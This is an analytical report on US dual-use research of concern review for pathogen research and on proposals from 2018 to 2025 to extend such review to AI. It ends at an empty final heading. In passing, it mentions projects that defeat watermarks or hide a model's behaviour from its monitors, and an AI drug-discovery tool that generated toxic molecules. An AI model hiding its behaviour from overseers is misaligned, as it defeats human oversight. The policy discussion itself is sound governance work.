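# Proposals to extend dual-use research of concern review to artificial intelligence research

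## How dual-use research review works in the life sciences

Dual-use research has a legitimate purpose, but others could use its results to cause harm. Much of biology is dual-use. Since 2012 the United States has required extra review for a small part of it, known as dual-use research of concern (DURC), whose results could be used to cause serious harm with little further work. A committee at the scientist's institution weighs the risks and benefits, and the federal agency funding the work must approve a plan for limiting the risks before the research goes ahead.

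Since 2018, researchers, think tanks, biosecurity groups and governments have proposed similar review for artificial intelligence (AI) research. Some proposals would cover all AI research, and others only models trained on biological data. They reuse parts of the life-sciences system, such as its committees, its list of worrying experimental results or its control over grant money. Officials designed those parts for laboratories that handle pathogens.

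### From the Fink report to the 2024 policy

The system goes back to *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, a 2004 report by a US National Academies committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink. It is usually called the Fink report. The committee found that federal rules already dealt with stolen pathogens and laboratory safety, but that nobody had the authority to review an experiment before it began and judge whether its potential for misuse outweighed its benefits. It named seven classes of "experiments of concern", including work that would make a vaccine ineffective or a pathogen more transmissible. The committee wanted the biosafety committees that universities already ran for genetic-engineering research to review these experiments first and refer hard cases to a national committee. It left publication to the voluntary judgment of scientists and journals, because it feared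 that vague official categories of sensitive information would drive researchers away from biodefense.

The committee also asked for a standing board of scientists and security experts, and the government created one, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). In 2007 the board defined DURC, and officials adapted its definition for the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012). The policy defines DURC as life-sciences research that, based on current understanding, can reasonably be expected to yield information, knowledge, technologies or products that someone could directly misapply. The misuse must pose "a significant threat with broad potential consequences" to public health and safety, crops and other plants, animals, the environment, national security or materiel (food, water, equipment and supplies).

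The 2012 policy required federal agencies to look for such research among the projects they funded or ran. The *United States Government Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use* (2014) gave a parallel job to universities, companies and other federally funded institutions, on the reasoning that they know best what goes on in their own laboratories.

Separate rules developed for pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) traces them to a dispute in 2011 and 2012 over research funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) on how H5N1 bird flu spreads. After that dispute and several unrelated safety incidents in government laboratories, the White House paused funding in October 2014 for some experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. In January 2017 it gave departments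 guidance on reviewing such work, and in December the Department of Health and Human Services issued its own framework, the only agency to do so.

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern*, issued in May 2024, merged the two lines of oversight and took effect on May 6, 2025. A presidential order issued the day before it took effect called for the policy to be revised or replaced, according to *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a web page from ASPR, the federal health department's preparedness office. The government replaced the policy in July 2026.

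### One project on its way through review

Under the 2012 and 2014 policies, review applies only to research that involves one of 15 agents and toxins. They are the Ebola, Marburg, foot-and-mouth disease and rinderpest viruses; highly pathogenic avian influenza virus; the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus; the two smallpox viruses, variola major and variola minor; the bacteria that cause anthrax, plague, tularemia, glanders and melioidosis; botulinum neurotoxin; and the strains of *Clostridium botulinum* that make it.

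Federal law already regulated all 15 as "select agents". People who work with select agents undergo an FBI risk assessment, and their laboratories need safeguards against accident and theft. Those rules do not cover research information. NIH's *Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences* (2014), a set of frequently asked questions, explains that DURC review exists largely to fill that gap. Officials kept the list to 15 because many institutions had never done this kind of review, but they left open the possibility of expanding it.

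An agent alone does not bring a project fully into scope. The research must also produce, aim to produce, or stand a reasonable chance of producing at least one of seven experimental effects of concern. In plain words, it would:

1. make the agent or toxin more harmful;
2. defeat immunity or a vaccine against it, without a clinical or agricultural reason;
3. make it resist useful drugs or other protective measures, or help it escape detection;
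4. make it hardier, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. change which species or tissues it can infect;
6. make a host population more susceptible to it;
7. create or bring back a listed agent that has died out or that people have eradicated.

NIH and ASPR's *A Case Study Approach to the Institutional DURC Oversight Policy* (2015), a training exercise for institutions, presents a fictional case in which Dr. Jameson, a microbiologist at Boyle University, studies the tularemia bacterium. He begins with a weakened strain that the select-agent rules exempt, so the DURC policy does not apply. Nine months later he wants to switch to a fully virulent strain, which is a listed agent. He must therefore notify the university's institutional review entity (IRE), the committee that judges whether the policy covers a project and what safeguards the project needs.

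An IRE has at least five members, who do not review projects in which they have a stake. A university can set up a new committee, add people to its existing biosafety committee or use an outside committee. Boyle's committee consists of professors of immunology, microbiology and neurology, the biosafety officer and the director of research compliance. Scientists can submit the notice with paperwork they already file. Under UC San Diego's *Dual Use Research of Concern (DURC)* procedure, for example, investigators submit it through the university's biohazard authorization program.

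Much depends on the investigator at this point, because Jameson himself has to notice that his project involves a listed agent and give the first opinion on whether any of the seven effects will follow. The committee then checks that opinion. In this case it expects none of the effects, so the review ends without a report to the funder. Jameson has to return to the committee only if the work changes.

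A year later, Boyle plans a new experiment, and the committee expects it to have two of the listed effects, making the bacterium more harmful and better able to evade immunity. Involving a listed agent and a listed effect is not enough to make a project DURC. The committee must also apply the definition itself, which means judging how easily someone could misuse the results and how bad the consequences would be. It decides that the experiment meets the definition.

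A review committee can find that a project involves a listed agent and a listed effect and still decide that it is not dual-use research of concern (DURC). *Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences* (2014), a volume of cases that NIH published as a companion to its questions and answers of the same title, gives an example. A drug company tests new antimicrobials against the tularemia bacterium and may produce resistant strains along the way. The committee decides that this is not DURC because other classes of drug would probably still work against the strains and the company will destroy them without further study.

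Both projects combine a listed agent with a listed effect, so the institution must report both findings to the funder within 30 days. For DURC, it must also send a draft risk mitigation plan within 90 days of the committee's decision. The funder should respond within 30 days and settle the plan within 60. The scientist may not start the DURC part of the work until the funder approves the plan.

The committee looks at Jameson's containment and at whether existing drugs would treat an infection. Under his plan, he must report the results of tests in cells before he moves on to animals, and he agrees to let the funder look over his manuscript before he publishes. He will also train his staff in the plan's conditions and send the committee an update every six months. The funder approves the plan in three weeks. After that, the committee has to review it at least once a year.

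If a plan like this cannot contain the risks, the 2012 policy allows funders, as a last resort, to classify the research, refuse or end its funding, or ask authors to voluntarily leave details out of a publication. According to NIH guidance, a DURC label does not in itself mean that scientists should not do the work or publish it.

The policies do not have the force of law, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024), such rules become mandatory in practice when agencies write them into the terms of a grant or contract. If an institution does not comply, the funder can suspend, limit or end the grant in question, and the institution can also lose federal funding for its other life-sciences research. An institution that takes any federal funding for life sciences must review all of its work with the listed agents, including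 work that private donors pay for, while a company that takes none has no duty to review anything. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate from the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific that a quarter of US research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. Some of those firms presumably hold federal grants, so the share that is exempt from review must be smaller.

### What the 2024 policy changed

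The 2024 policy kept this basic sequence but applied it to more research. Category 1, the successor to the older DURC rules, covered every select agent, every pathogen in the highest of NIH's four risk groups, and most in the second-highest. The policy also expanded the seven effects to nine outcomes. COGR, an association of research universities, told its members to expect a "substantial increase" in the number of projects their committees would have to review.

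The definition of DURC also became less strict. Research now qualified if someone could misuse its results "with no, or only minor, modification", whereas the older text had required direct misapplication. The potential consequences no longer had to be broad. Officials defined "reasonably anticipated" to mean that scientists with relevant expertise would expect the outcome with a non-trivial likelihood, which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely.

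Category 2 covered research involving pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential (PEPPs), which are pathogens that experiments have made more transmissible, more virulent or better able to evade immunity, so that they could cause a pandemic. After the institution reviewed a project, a department-level panel reassessed its risks and benefits and asked whether a safer method could answer the same question. Panel members could not report directly to the head of the office that might fund the project. A senior official, generally an assistant secretary or above, made the final decision.

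### Five features and four stages of adoption

Any review scheme of this kind has to settle five matters, whether it deals with bacteria or with software.

| Feature | Question | Answer in the 2014 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Scope test | What does review cover? | Research with one of 15 agents and one of seven effects; full oversight if it also meets the DURC definition |
| Trigger | What starts a review? | The investigator's notice that a project involves a listed agent |
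| Reviewer | Who decides? | The IRE, then the federal funder |
| Mitigation plan | What safeguards follow? | A written plan for doing and communicating the work, with the funder's approval and a yearly check |
| Enforcement lever | What happens to those who do not comply? | Loss of federal life-sciences funding |

Someone could adopt some of the five elements without the others, for example by copying the committee but leaving out the funding penalty, or by keeping the penalty but replacing the list of agents. The result would be a different scheme, even if it were still called DURC review.

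Schemes also differ in status. A scheme is *proposed only* if no government or institution has put it into use, and *adopted as voluntary guidance* if a body has issued it without attaching a penalty. It is *adopted as a binding condition* if people must comply to keep their funding or some other permission, as with the 2014 policy, and *withdrawn* if its issuer has taken it back.

### Why an AI model is not a "biological agent"

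Proposals for AI cover two kinds of model. A biological AI model, also called a biological design tool, is trained mainly on biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, and predicts or designs biological molecules. A researcher might enter a protein's sequence and get back a predicted shape, or specify a property and get back new sequences to try in the laboratory. A general-purpose model, such as the large language models behind chatbots, is trained on material about almost every subject. It can explain a laboratory method, write code to analyze an experiment, or draft a contract. An IRE full of biologists would recognize a biological AI model as part of its own field, but a general-purpose model may come from a company that does no life-sciences research.

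An AI model is not a biological agent under the US policies on dual-use research of concern. The 2012 and 2014 policies list 15 specific agents and toxins. The 2024 policy defines a biological agent as a microorganism, infectious material, or a natural or synthetic component of either, that can cause disease or death, spoil food and supplies, or damage the environment. A model is software, even if its training data included the genome of every listed pathogen.

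Under the 2014 policy, "life sciences" includes bioinformatics and modeling, and the definition of DURC covers information and technologies as well as organisms, so some biological AI models arguably meet that definition word for word. But a committee applies the definition only after finding a listed agent and a listed effect, and in silico research (done wholly by computer) works with sequences and code and has no agent to declare. A team that trains a model on virus genomes therefore has nothing to notify. If a laboratory later tests one of the model's designs in a listed virus, that experiment goes to the IRE like any other with the same virus. Institutions were always free to review the computer work too, and in 2024 the U.S. government issued voluntary guidance encouraging them to review some of it.

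## Early calls for misuse review of machine learning research, 2018 to 2022

The first proposals to review AI research for misuse dealt with machine learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns a task from data. Most came from people worried about forged video, automated hacking and propaganda, and the proposals had little to do with biology. Nearly all would have started review when researchers were ready to publish, whereas DURC review starts before an experiment does.

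### Review before publication

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) followed a workshop in Oxford in 2017. Its 26 authors came from universities, think tanks and companies, including the AI developer OpenAI. The paper pointed out that machine learning researchers publish most of their work openly, often with the code, and that the more a team shares, the less skill and computing power anyone else needs to reproduce the result. As a question for further research, it asked whether some findings, such as work on digital security or on ways to fool AI systems, should go through "some kind of risk assessment to determine what level of openness is appropriate". It also asked whether such a step would be premature.

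A team that found a danger would have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. It could describe the idea but withhold the trained model, delay the paper, offer the capability as an online service with limits on its use, or share it only with trusted organizations. The authors also imagined an institution that would hold a paper back until safeguards existed, while the researchers kept the credit for being first.

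Brundage and colleagues wrote that risk assessment before publication was already the norm in biotechnology and computer security. They cited the dispute over gain-of-function research, in which scientists make organisms more dangerous in order to study them, as the kind of debate AI needed. The precedent in biology was weaker than they suggested, because DURC review covered only a short list of agents and relied largely on authors' cooperation to keep details out of print. They did acknowledge that biologists restrict very few publications. They were also wary of export controls on cryptography as a precedent, because cryptography, like AI, consists of algorithms that run on ordinary computers and have many legitimate uses.

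In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a passable news article from a two-sentence prompt, but released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to produce fake news and spam in bulk. It published a larger version in May and offered the two largest to partners who were working on defenses. *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (Crootof, 2019) recounts that some critics accused the company of scaremongering for publicity, but other developers followed its example. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI held back the large version of their own text generator, and a programmer who had rebuilt the full GPT-2 by himself decided not to release it. In each case the developers judged the risks of their own work. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane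 and Dafoe, 2020) examines the disputed question of whether publication helps attackers or defenders more.

Rebecca Crootof, a law professor who co-wrote the 2018 report, thought the field needed shared principles for such decisions and, eventually, institutions to apply them. She listed ten factors to weigh, including who might be harmed, how severe and how likely the harm is, whether anyone could reverse it, and what society would lose if the work stayed private. She left open who should weigh them. The reviewer could be the research team, its employer, an independent board, a government or an international body, and different harms might need different reviewers.

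Crootof also saw that a company could cite safety as a pretext for guarding its commercial secrets. She answered that a developer can still disclose what a system does and why it is withholding the system, so that others can judge those reasons. Because nobody can take back a publication or foresee every misuse, caution always seems the better choice, but a field that strictly followed this logic would publish very little. She had no comparable answer to this second problem. She pointed to the life sciences, nuclear research and cryptography as sources of release norms, but borrowed no particular rule from them. She came closest to the DURC system when she suggested that government contracts and philanthropic grants could depend on a thorough risk assessment.

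In *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) considered what research on synthetic media (audio, video, images and text that software has generated or altered) could learn from other fields. In biosafety, laboratories handle each organism under one of several safety levels, assigned by bodies such as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In computer security, researchers warn the maker of a flawed product before they tell the public. Institutional review boards (IRBs), which protect human research subjects, examine studies case by case. Ovadya and Whittlestone suggested that machine learning might need its own guidelines for choosing how to release a system, training in how to use them, and an organization to run the process. One option was a set of "release safety levels", under which people who passed an audit could see all the material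 at their level.

Biosafety levels exist to stop organisms from infecting laboratory staff or escaping, so the survey draws on accident prevention here. It does not cover DURC review, which deals with the misuse of knowledge, and it leaves open whether any of these practices worked well in the fields they came from.

Ovadya and Whittlestone acknowledged that restricting individual papers might fail, for several reasons. Two harmless papers can be dangerous in combination, and a field can reach a dangerous capability through steps too small to draw objections. Some of the field's ordinary goals, such as convincing computer dialogue, are open to misuse as soon as researchers achieve them. A rival laboratory can also publish what another has withheld. Ovadya and Whittlestone thought a delay could still be worthwhile if it gave others time to build defenses. They recommended regular workshops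 and expert evaluation of research proposals, possibly paid. They also recommended a proper system for vetting people who asked to use sensitive models, at a time when researchers often checked such people by searching for them on Google.

The most developed plan of the period was the Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021). The partnership, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies, universities and advocacy groups, drew its six recommendations from two years of meetings. Two of them concern conferences and journals. Under the first, peer reviewers would judge whether authors had thought seriously about the consequences of their work, as they already judge whether authors know the earlier literature. Under the second, a separate panel from several disciplines would consider papers that were good enough to publish but posed a significant risk, and look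 for a safer way to publish them, such as cutting some passages or giving the code only to vetted people.

The panel was not to rely on the authors' account of the risks, because authors who expected a rejection would learn to understate the risks. DURC review has a similar weakness because it starts from the investigator's own assessment.

The Partnership on AI also asked the field to consider adopting two practices from the life sciences. The first was a set of risk levels modeled on biosafety levels, with extra scrutiny for research that, for instance, makes some activity vastly easier to scale up or lets a machine impersonate a person. The list was rough, and only a later proposal tried to adapt the seven experimental effects of concern to language models. The second was an advisory board like the NSABB. The partnership had doubts about this idea because of the H5N1 bird flu dispute.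 The board had recommended cutting parts of the research before publication, then changed its mind after seeing a revised manuscript, so nobody found out whether its first recommendation would have had any effect.

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, required authors to add a broader impact statement, which did not count toward the page limit. Reviewers could refer papers that concerned them to a separate group of ethics reviewers, and the program chairs made the final decision. For 2021 the conference introduced a checklist covering societal impact, reproducibility, transparency and research ethics.

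| Feature | Brundage and colleagues | Crootof | Ovadya and Whittlestone | Partnership on AI | NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope test | Areas of special concern, such as digital security | Any AI research, weighed on ten factors | Machine learning open to misuse, judged case by case | Any AI paper, with more scrutiny for bigger advances | Every submitted paper |
| Trigger | A plan to publish | A plan to publish | A plan to release a paper, model or data | Submission, then a warning of significant risk | Submission, then a reviewer's referral |
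| Reviewer | Left open | Left open, possibly several bodies | Outside experts and a new coordinating body | Peer reviewers, then a separate panel | Peer and ethics reviewers, then program chairs |
| Mitigation plan | Delay, partial release or limited access | Limited release, with public reasons | A choice of what to release, when and to whom | Cuts, staged release or restricted code | A statement or checklist from the authors |
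| Enforcement lever | None | None fixed; grants and liability suggested | None | Refusal to publish | Rejection |
| Adoption status | Proposed only | Proposed only | Proposed only | Proposed only | Adopted as a binding condition of submission |

The Partnership on AI called its paper a basis for further discussion and had no authority over any conference. NeurIPS had authority only over people who wanted a place on its program, and a team could skip the conference and post its paper and code online.

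### Review before funding

A 2022 paper by Fabio Urbina and colleagues gave a chemical example of the general worry about misuse. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), the company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals was preparing a talk for an arms control conference when it found that its drug-discovery software could generate 40,000 highly toxic molecules, including a nerve agent, within hours. The company's scientists said the possibility had never occurred to them before. Nobody made any of the molecules, so their toxicity was only predicted, and anyone who wanted to use one would still have had to make it or pay someone else to. This did little to reassure Urbina and colleagues, who considered commercial chemical synthesis poorly regulated.

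"Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery" (2022) called for more discussion of misuse at scientific conferences and better ethics training, especially for computing students. It suggested that developers could offer a public interface to a model and supply the code and data only on request, which would give them more control over how people used it. It also proposed a hotline for reporting anyone developing toxic molecules for non-medical purposes to the authorities, and broader-impact statements in applications to funders and review boards, so that someone would consider misuse before the work began.

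The proposal was only a sketch of a review scheme. It covered AI for drug discovery as a whole, with no test for identifying the dangerous projects in that field. A grant application or a call to the hotline would start a review by funders, existing boards or the authorities. The main safeguard was controlled access to models, and there were no penalties. This report classes the scheme as proposed only.

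Stanford University began asking researchers for ethics statements in 2020. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe the first year of the university's Ethics and Society Review, which they designed and ran. They thought that conference rules came too late, when a team had already settled on its data and methods, and that voluntary checklists reached only the people who cared enough to use them. Institutional review boards (IRBs) protect the subjects of a study, and under federal rules they should not consider the long-range effects of applying its findings. Most AI researchers at Stanford never went before an IRB, but many needed grants, so the review was tied to funding.

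Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) funded the grants in the pilot. Applicants attached a statement, usually about a page long, on the risks their project posed to society and how they would address them. Early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, so the organizers began to require specific design decisions as well. HAI first used scientific merit to choose the proposals it wanted to fund. At least two professors then read each proposal, scored their concern from 1 to 5 and wrote comments, and the full panel met to discuss the hardest cases. Some teams passed at once, while others had to reply and did not receive their money until the process was over. The panel could recommend against a grant, but HAI made the final decision.

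In the first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals and asked 16 of the teams to respond to its concerns, including all six applicants for large grants and 10 of the 35 applicants for small "seed" grants. Three of the seed teams went through more than one round. The panel eventually supported every proposal. Misuse was a common topic. Researchers raised it in 10 of the 35 seed proposals and panelists in 8, but they usually meant something like surveillance by an authoritarian government.

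The panel could be lenient about such a risk. One seed project team wanted to build models that interpret satellite and similar images for environmental purposes, and acknowledged that authoritarian states could use them for mass surveillance. The team argued that those states already had the means to build their own models, and promised to work only on sustainability. The panelists objected that naming a danger does nothing to prevent it and that the team was assuming what such states would find attractive. They still let the project through, sending suggestions but not asking for a reply.

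All 23 seed-grant teams that answered a survey said they would submit to the review again, and 58% said it had influenced the design of their project. One engineer recalled that the prospect of the panel had led the team to spend two hours thinking of bad ways to use its own technology. In interviews with researchers from 15 projects, only four people could point to a concrete change they had made. All of this evidence is self-reported, and it cannot show whether the review prevented any misuse. Bernstein and colleagues also caution that they did not measure attitudes beforehand and that a few applicants had chosen the program because of the review.

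Bernstein and colleagues compared their process with an IRB, but it works more like DURC review than any other proposal from these years does. A faculty committee reviews proposals before the work starts, researchers commit to safeguards in writing, the commitments are revisited every year, and grant funding depends on the review. The big difference is in scope, because Stanford has no list of agents or effects and the panel reviews every proposal that HAI wants to fund. That is manageable for a few dozen grants a year and avoids having to define dangerous AI research in advance, but it also leaves the panel without a fixed standard for deciding when a risk is too great.

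HAI has made the review a binding condition of its grants. In a submission to the National Science Foundation, Stanford HAI (2024) reported that the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million. Deliberate misuse came up in 61% of HAI projects, second only to bias. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* call still requires applicants to go through an ethics and society review.

One of the later projects, which resembled the case that had alarmed Urbina and colleagues, proposed an algorithm to predict the toxicity of new chemicals. While writing its statement, the team realized that someone could use the tool to find poisons. It offered to publicize the intended uses and monitor use. The panel thought the tool would attract malicious users and pressed for further measures. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, concluded that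 the existing guidance was inadequate, and asked the panel for help. According to Stanford HAI, that request led the review's organizers to start work on a framework for addressing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

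## A proposal to apply the seven experimental effects to language models

US biology policy lists seven experimental effects of concern, whereas Stanford's panel works without a list of dangerous results. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023), by Grinbaum and Adomaitis of the French research center CEA-Saclay, rewrites all seven effects for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), and for large language models in particular. It is the most literal attempt to apply the life-sciences system to AI.

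### Whether the definition is limited to biology

Grinbaum and Adomaitis suggest reserving the term "dual use" for technologies with a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm, whether through malice or negligence. They set aside two other common meanings. Export rules apply the term to goods with both civilian and military uses. Other writers apply it to anything that people can use for good or ill, which would include kitchen knives, although it would be strange to hold a knife maker responsible for a stabbing.

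They then quote a definition of DURC that they attribute to the Fink report. It covers research whose foreseeable results could be "directly diverted and/or pose a threat" to people's health, farming, the natural world or national security. They grant that the Fink committee and the NSABB had the life sciences in mind, but see nothing in the definition's wording that excludes AI.

The proposal's reading of the quoted sentence is fair, but the US government's own definition of DURC is narrower. The 2012 policy refers explicitly to life-sciences research. It also requires both that someone could directly misapply the results and that the misuse would pose a significant threat, whereas the "and/or" in the quoted sentence includes research that meets only one of these conditions. The idea behind DURC could therefore apply to AI, but someone would still have to write a new policy.

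Grinbaum and Adomaitis also address the objection that dangerous organisms usually exist in nature while people make AI systems. They reply that the H5N1 viruses that caused the dispute of 2011 and 2012 did not exist in nature either, because scientists engineered them. This rebuts the contrast between natural and artificial, but a committee can still identify an engineered flu virus from a list of agents, and Grinbaum and Adomaitis offer no comparable list for language models.

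Grinbaum and Adomaitis think biology is a better precedent than nuclear physics because more people can take part in it. Harmful use of nuclear science takes a government's effort and scarce, closely monitored materials. Language models were already becoming cheap in 2023, when a Stanford group published a low-cost method for building a capable one, Alpaca. Grinbaum and Adomaitis compare this to the registry of standard biological parts that helped amateurs take up synthetic biology.

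### The seven effects rewritten

| Original effect | Version for language models |
|---|---|
| Makes an agent or toxin more harmful | Models can produce persuasive disinformation and deepfakes, and can strengthen cyberattacks |
| Defeats immunity or a vaccine without a clinical or agricultural reason | Models have outpaced fact-checking, detection tools and watermarks (hidden signals that mark text as machine-made), and can slip subtle errors into code, legal texts or medical statements |
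| Resists drugs or other protective measures, or escapes detection | Models behave in unpredictable or undetectable ways, and developers release them without enough protection against copying and other attacks |
| Makes an agent hardier, more transmissible or easier to spread | Models can disguise malicious code or intent, and produce harmful text faster than people can control it |
| Changes which species or tissues an agent can infect | Models are cheap to copy and deploy, so more people can misuse them |
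| Makes a host population more susceptible | People come to depend on models and lose trust in other sources, so abuse does more damage |
| Creates a new agent or brings back an extinct one | Models develop unexpected abilities that lead to new kinds of harm, or apply known harms in new ways |

The original effects describe a change that an experiment would make to a particular organism, so a committee can ask, for example, whether the tularemia bacterium will be more harmful after the experiment than before. The new versions mostly describe what language models in general can do. With a useful list, a committee would flag an application to build a program that writes phishing emails tailored to each victim, but not one to build a model that summarizes hospital notes.

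The version of "more harmful" comes close to working. If the committee asked whether a project would make disinformation or cyberattacks more effective than they already are, it would stop the phishing program. But as written, the criterion is only that people can use language models for such purposes, which is also true of the general-purpose model on which a hospital would probably build its summarizer. The stricter question is also flawed, because a training method that makes a model better at writing and programming is likely to make it better at fraud and hacking too.

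Of the seven effects, disrupting immunity translates best to language models. Watermarks and detection tools are defenses, and a project to defeat one is about as easy to recognize as an experiment to defeat a vaccine. But Grinbaum and Adomaitis write about the progress of the whole technology and do not single out such projects. They also leave out the exception for work with a clinical or agricultural reason. AI would need an equivalent exception, since researchers may attack a watermark to find out whether it works.

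Parts of the next two versions could also serve as tests, because a committee could identify the few projects that set out to hide a model's behavior from the people monitoring it or to disguise malicious code. The rest is too broad. Grinbaum and Adomaitis attribute unpredictable behavior to large language models in general, and every such model can write faster than people can check. Poor protection against copying is a weakness in the model, whereas the original effect concerns a pathogen becoming harder to fight.

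Of the seven adapted effects, "host range" is the furthest from its biological meaning. In biology, it covers experiments such as adapting a bird virus to infect mammals. Grinbaum and Adomaitis turn it into the cost of building and running a model. A committee using their version would have to worry about every project that makes models smaller, cheaper to train or easier to run, which is a large part of ordinary engineering in the field. That would include the hospital summarizer if the team wanted a version small enough for the hospital's own computers. Their version also concerns who could carry out an attack rather than who could be harmed by one. Research that let an attack reach new targets, such as speakers of a language that scammers write badly, would be closer to the biological effect.

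Dependence on AI may well make a population more vulnerable, but it develops as millions of people adopt products over several years, so a committee could not trace it to one application. New abilities raise a problem of timing, because a scientist who wants to recreate an extinct virus can declare this in advance, whereas Grinbaum and Adomaitis are worried about abilities that nobody planned. Their examples of new abilities, automated phishing and malicious code, largely repeat those they gave for "more harmful".

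US biology policy applies the effects together with a list of agents and a final judgment by the committee. Grinbaum and Adomaitis's proposal includes neither. They conclude from their criteria that research on generative AI, including language models, can count as DURC. This classifies a whole field without identifying the risky projects in it. They add that the label would not mean prohibiting the research.

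### Recommendations for models and products

Grinbaum and Adomaitis recommend testing models rather than a review committee. Standard benchmarks would measure how easily people could deliberately abuse a model, and independent human testers would look for unintended harm, a practice called red-teaming. Developers would publish the results with the model. They would also check their training data for bias and quality, and add watermarks that users would not notice but anyone could detect with a little effort.

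Grinbaum and Adomaitis also recommend dividing responsibility among everyone involved, from the programmers who design a model and the people who choose its training data to the companies that build on it and the final user. They cite the US health department's 2017 framework for pandemic pathogens as a precedent for such rules. They argue that researchers should not have to answer for everything their system might ever do, any more than parents do for their children. They also warn developers against filtering so heavily that the model's language becomes sterile.

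Most of these measures apply to a model or a product. Benchmarks and red-teaming require an already trained model. The equivalent in biology would be making the virus and then measuring how well it spreads. Developers could check their data before training, but Grinbaum and Adomaitis discuss this mainly as a matter of bias and accuracy. A developer could follow every recommendation without anyone asking whether a particular research project should go ahead.

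There is a reasonable case for testing, because a model's abilities are hard to predict and a developer can still decide not to release the model after testing it. But this makes testing a control on release, like most of the proposals from 2018 to 2022.

### Conceded limits and the value of a label

Grinbaum and Adomaitis acknowledge weaknesses in the DURC system. Restrictions could stop researchers from putting models online, and less established teams might struggle to comply. They also see a problem with the language of risk in US biosecurity guidelines, which told scientists to consider "highly unlikely but still credible" scenarios across 14 categories of damage. In their view, this suited regulators and lawyers better than working biologists, and the guidelines had no lasting impact on science.

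Weighing risks against benefits is also difficult. Experts still disagree about how useful gain-of-function research has been. Grinbaum and Adomaitis cite an analysis that lists 21 types of harm from language models, but they consider the benefits hard to quantify, partly because developers do not design these models for a specific purpose. They also doubt that a DURC framework could deal with slow changes, such as language models' influence on culture.

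Grinbaum and Adomaitis accept that any framework would lack the "teeth" to enforce it. Private companies develop most of the leading language models without much government funding, so a threat to withhold grants would have little effect on them. Developers are also spread over many countries, so rules in one may not prevent misuse in another. Grinbaum and Adomaitis suggest that the framework might consist of voluntary commitments or an industry body, but they are unsure whether companies can regulate themselves while promoting their own risky products.

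Grinbaum and Adomaitis nevertheless defend the label for its "symbolic and political value". They argue that treating language models as DURC would acknowledge their importance to society and help scientists and politicians anticipate conflicts over them. This defense holds whether or not the seven effects can distinguish one project from another. But politicians were already paying attention. The paper begins with President Biden's executive order on AI, the European Union's AI Act and the declaration from the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. And a label that covers the whole field would not help a committee choose between the phishing program and the hospital summarizer.

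### Ethics committees for all disciplines

Later proposals are more specific about who should review AI research. Brenneis, in *Assessing dual use risks in AI research* (2025), argues that AI is so difficult to govern that precautions have to begin early in the research process. He gives research ethics committees a central role, with reviews tailored to AI but comparable to those for medical research. Researchers would also use checklists and pre-register their studies by filing a plan before the work begins. His proposal restores the pre-experiment review that Grinbaum and Adomaitis left out, but it relies on scientists to govern themselves.

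Germany already has committees that could do this. In 2015, after the dispute over H5N1, the German Research Foundation, a research funder, and the Leopoldina, the national academy of sciences, set up a joint committee on research with security risks. By September 2024, at least 122 local committees were advising more than 300 research institutions, according to Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert in *Scientific Freedom and Security Interests in Times of Geopolitical Polarisation* (2024).

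These committees cover every discipline. They consider research that others could misuse to harm human dignity, life, health, freedom, property, the environment or peaceful coexistence. Research is "of concern" if the misuse could be direct and the damage significant. Because the definition includes freedom and dignity, it can cover a surveillance tool that doesn't threaten anyone's health.

The joint committee deliberately gives the local committees questions to ask rather than "red lines". The questions include whether the dangerous findings would be new, whether countermeasures exist and what harm might follow from not doing the research. The joint committee also prompts them to consider reviewing a project again later, when the risks may be easier to judge. A later review would suit AI projects in which nobody knows what a model can do until it exists. Some members of the joint committee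 have tried the questions in a simulated review of the experiment by Urbina and colleagues that generated toxic molecules.

The committees have little experience with AI, however. In a survey covering 2022 and 2023, they reported at least 30 projects. Seven were in biology, six in engineering and only two in computer science, while 15 had no stated field. Only about half of the institutions' contacts replied, so the real total is probably higher. Between 2016 and 2023, the committees reported at least 124 cases and gave nine entirely negative opinions. The two from 2022 and 2023 had more to do with the project's purpose or partners than with dangerous findings. One committee objected to an arms collaboration and another to Chinese partners who worked with the military.

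A committee's negative opinion is only advice, and the researcher decides what to do. Many researchers may not know that the committees exist, since the contact persons put the committees' visibility at less than 50% on average. The EU's AI Act does not fill the gap, because it exempts AI systems and models that developers use only for research.

Some of the same scholars have since tried to give the committees better tools. Brenneis co-wrote the *Guideline on dual use and misuse of research* (Heinrichs, Ergin Aslan and colleagues, 2025), which came out of a project funded by the federal research ministry. Hähnel, another co-author, proposes in *Conceptualizing dual use* to classify and evaluate dual-use risks along three dimensions. That could offer a way to compare projects from different fields without adapting a list of biological effects.

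Krauel and Frewer, in *Dual use concerns in artificial intelligence and the neurosciences* (2024), worry about medical research being used in war. They suggest an intergovernmental agency, not yet created, to monitor research and establish safeguards in all fields.

### A funder's review of sensitive technologies

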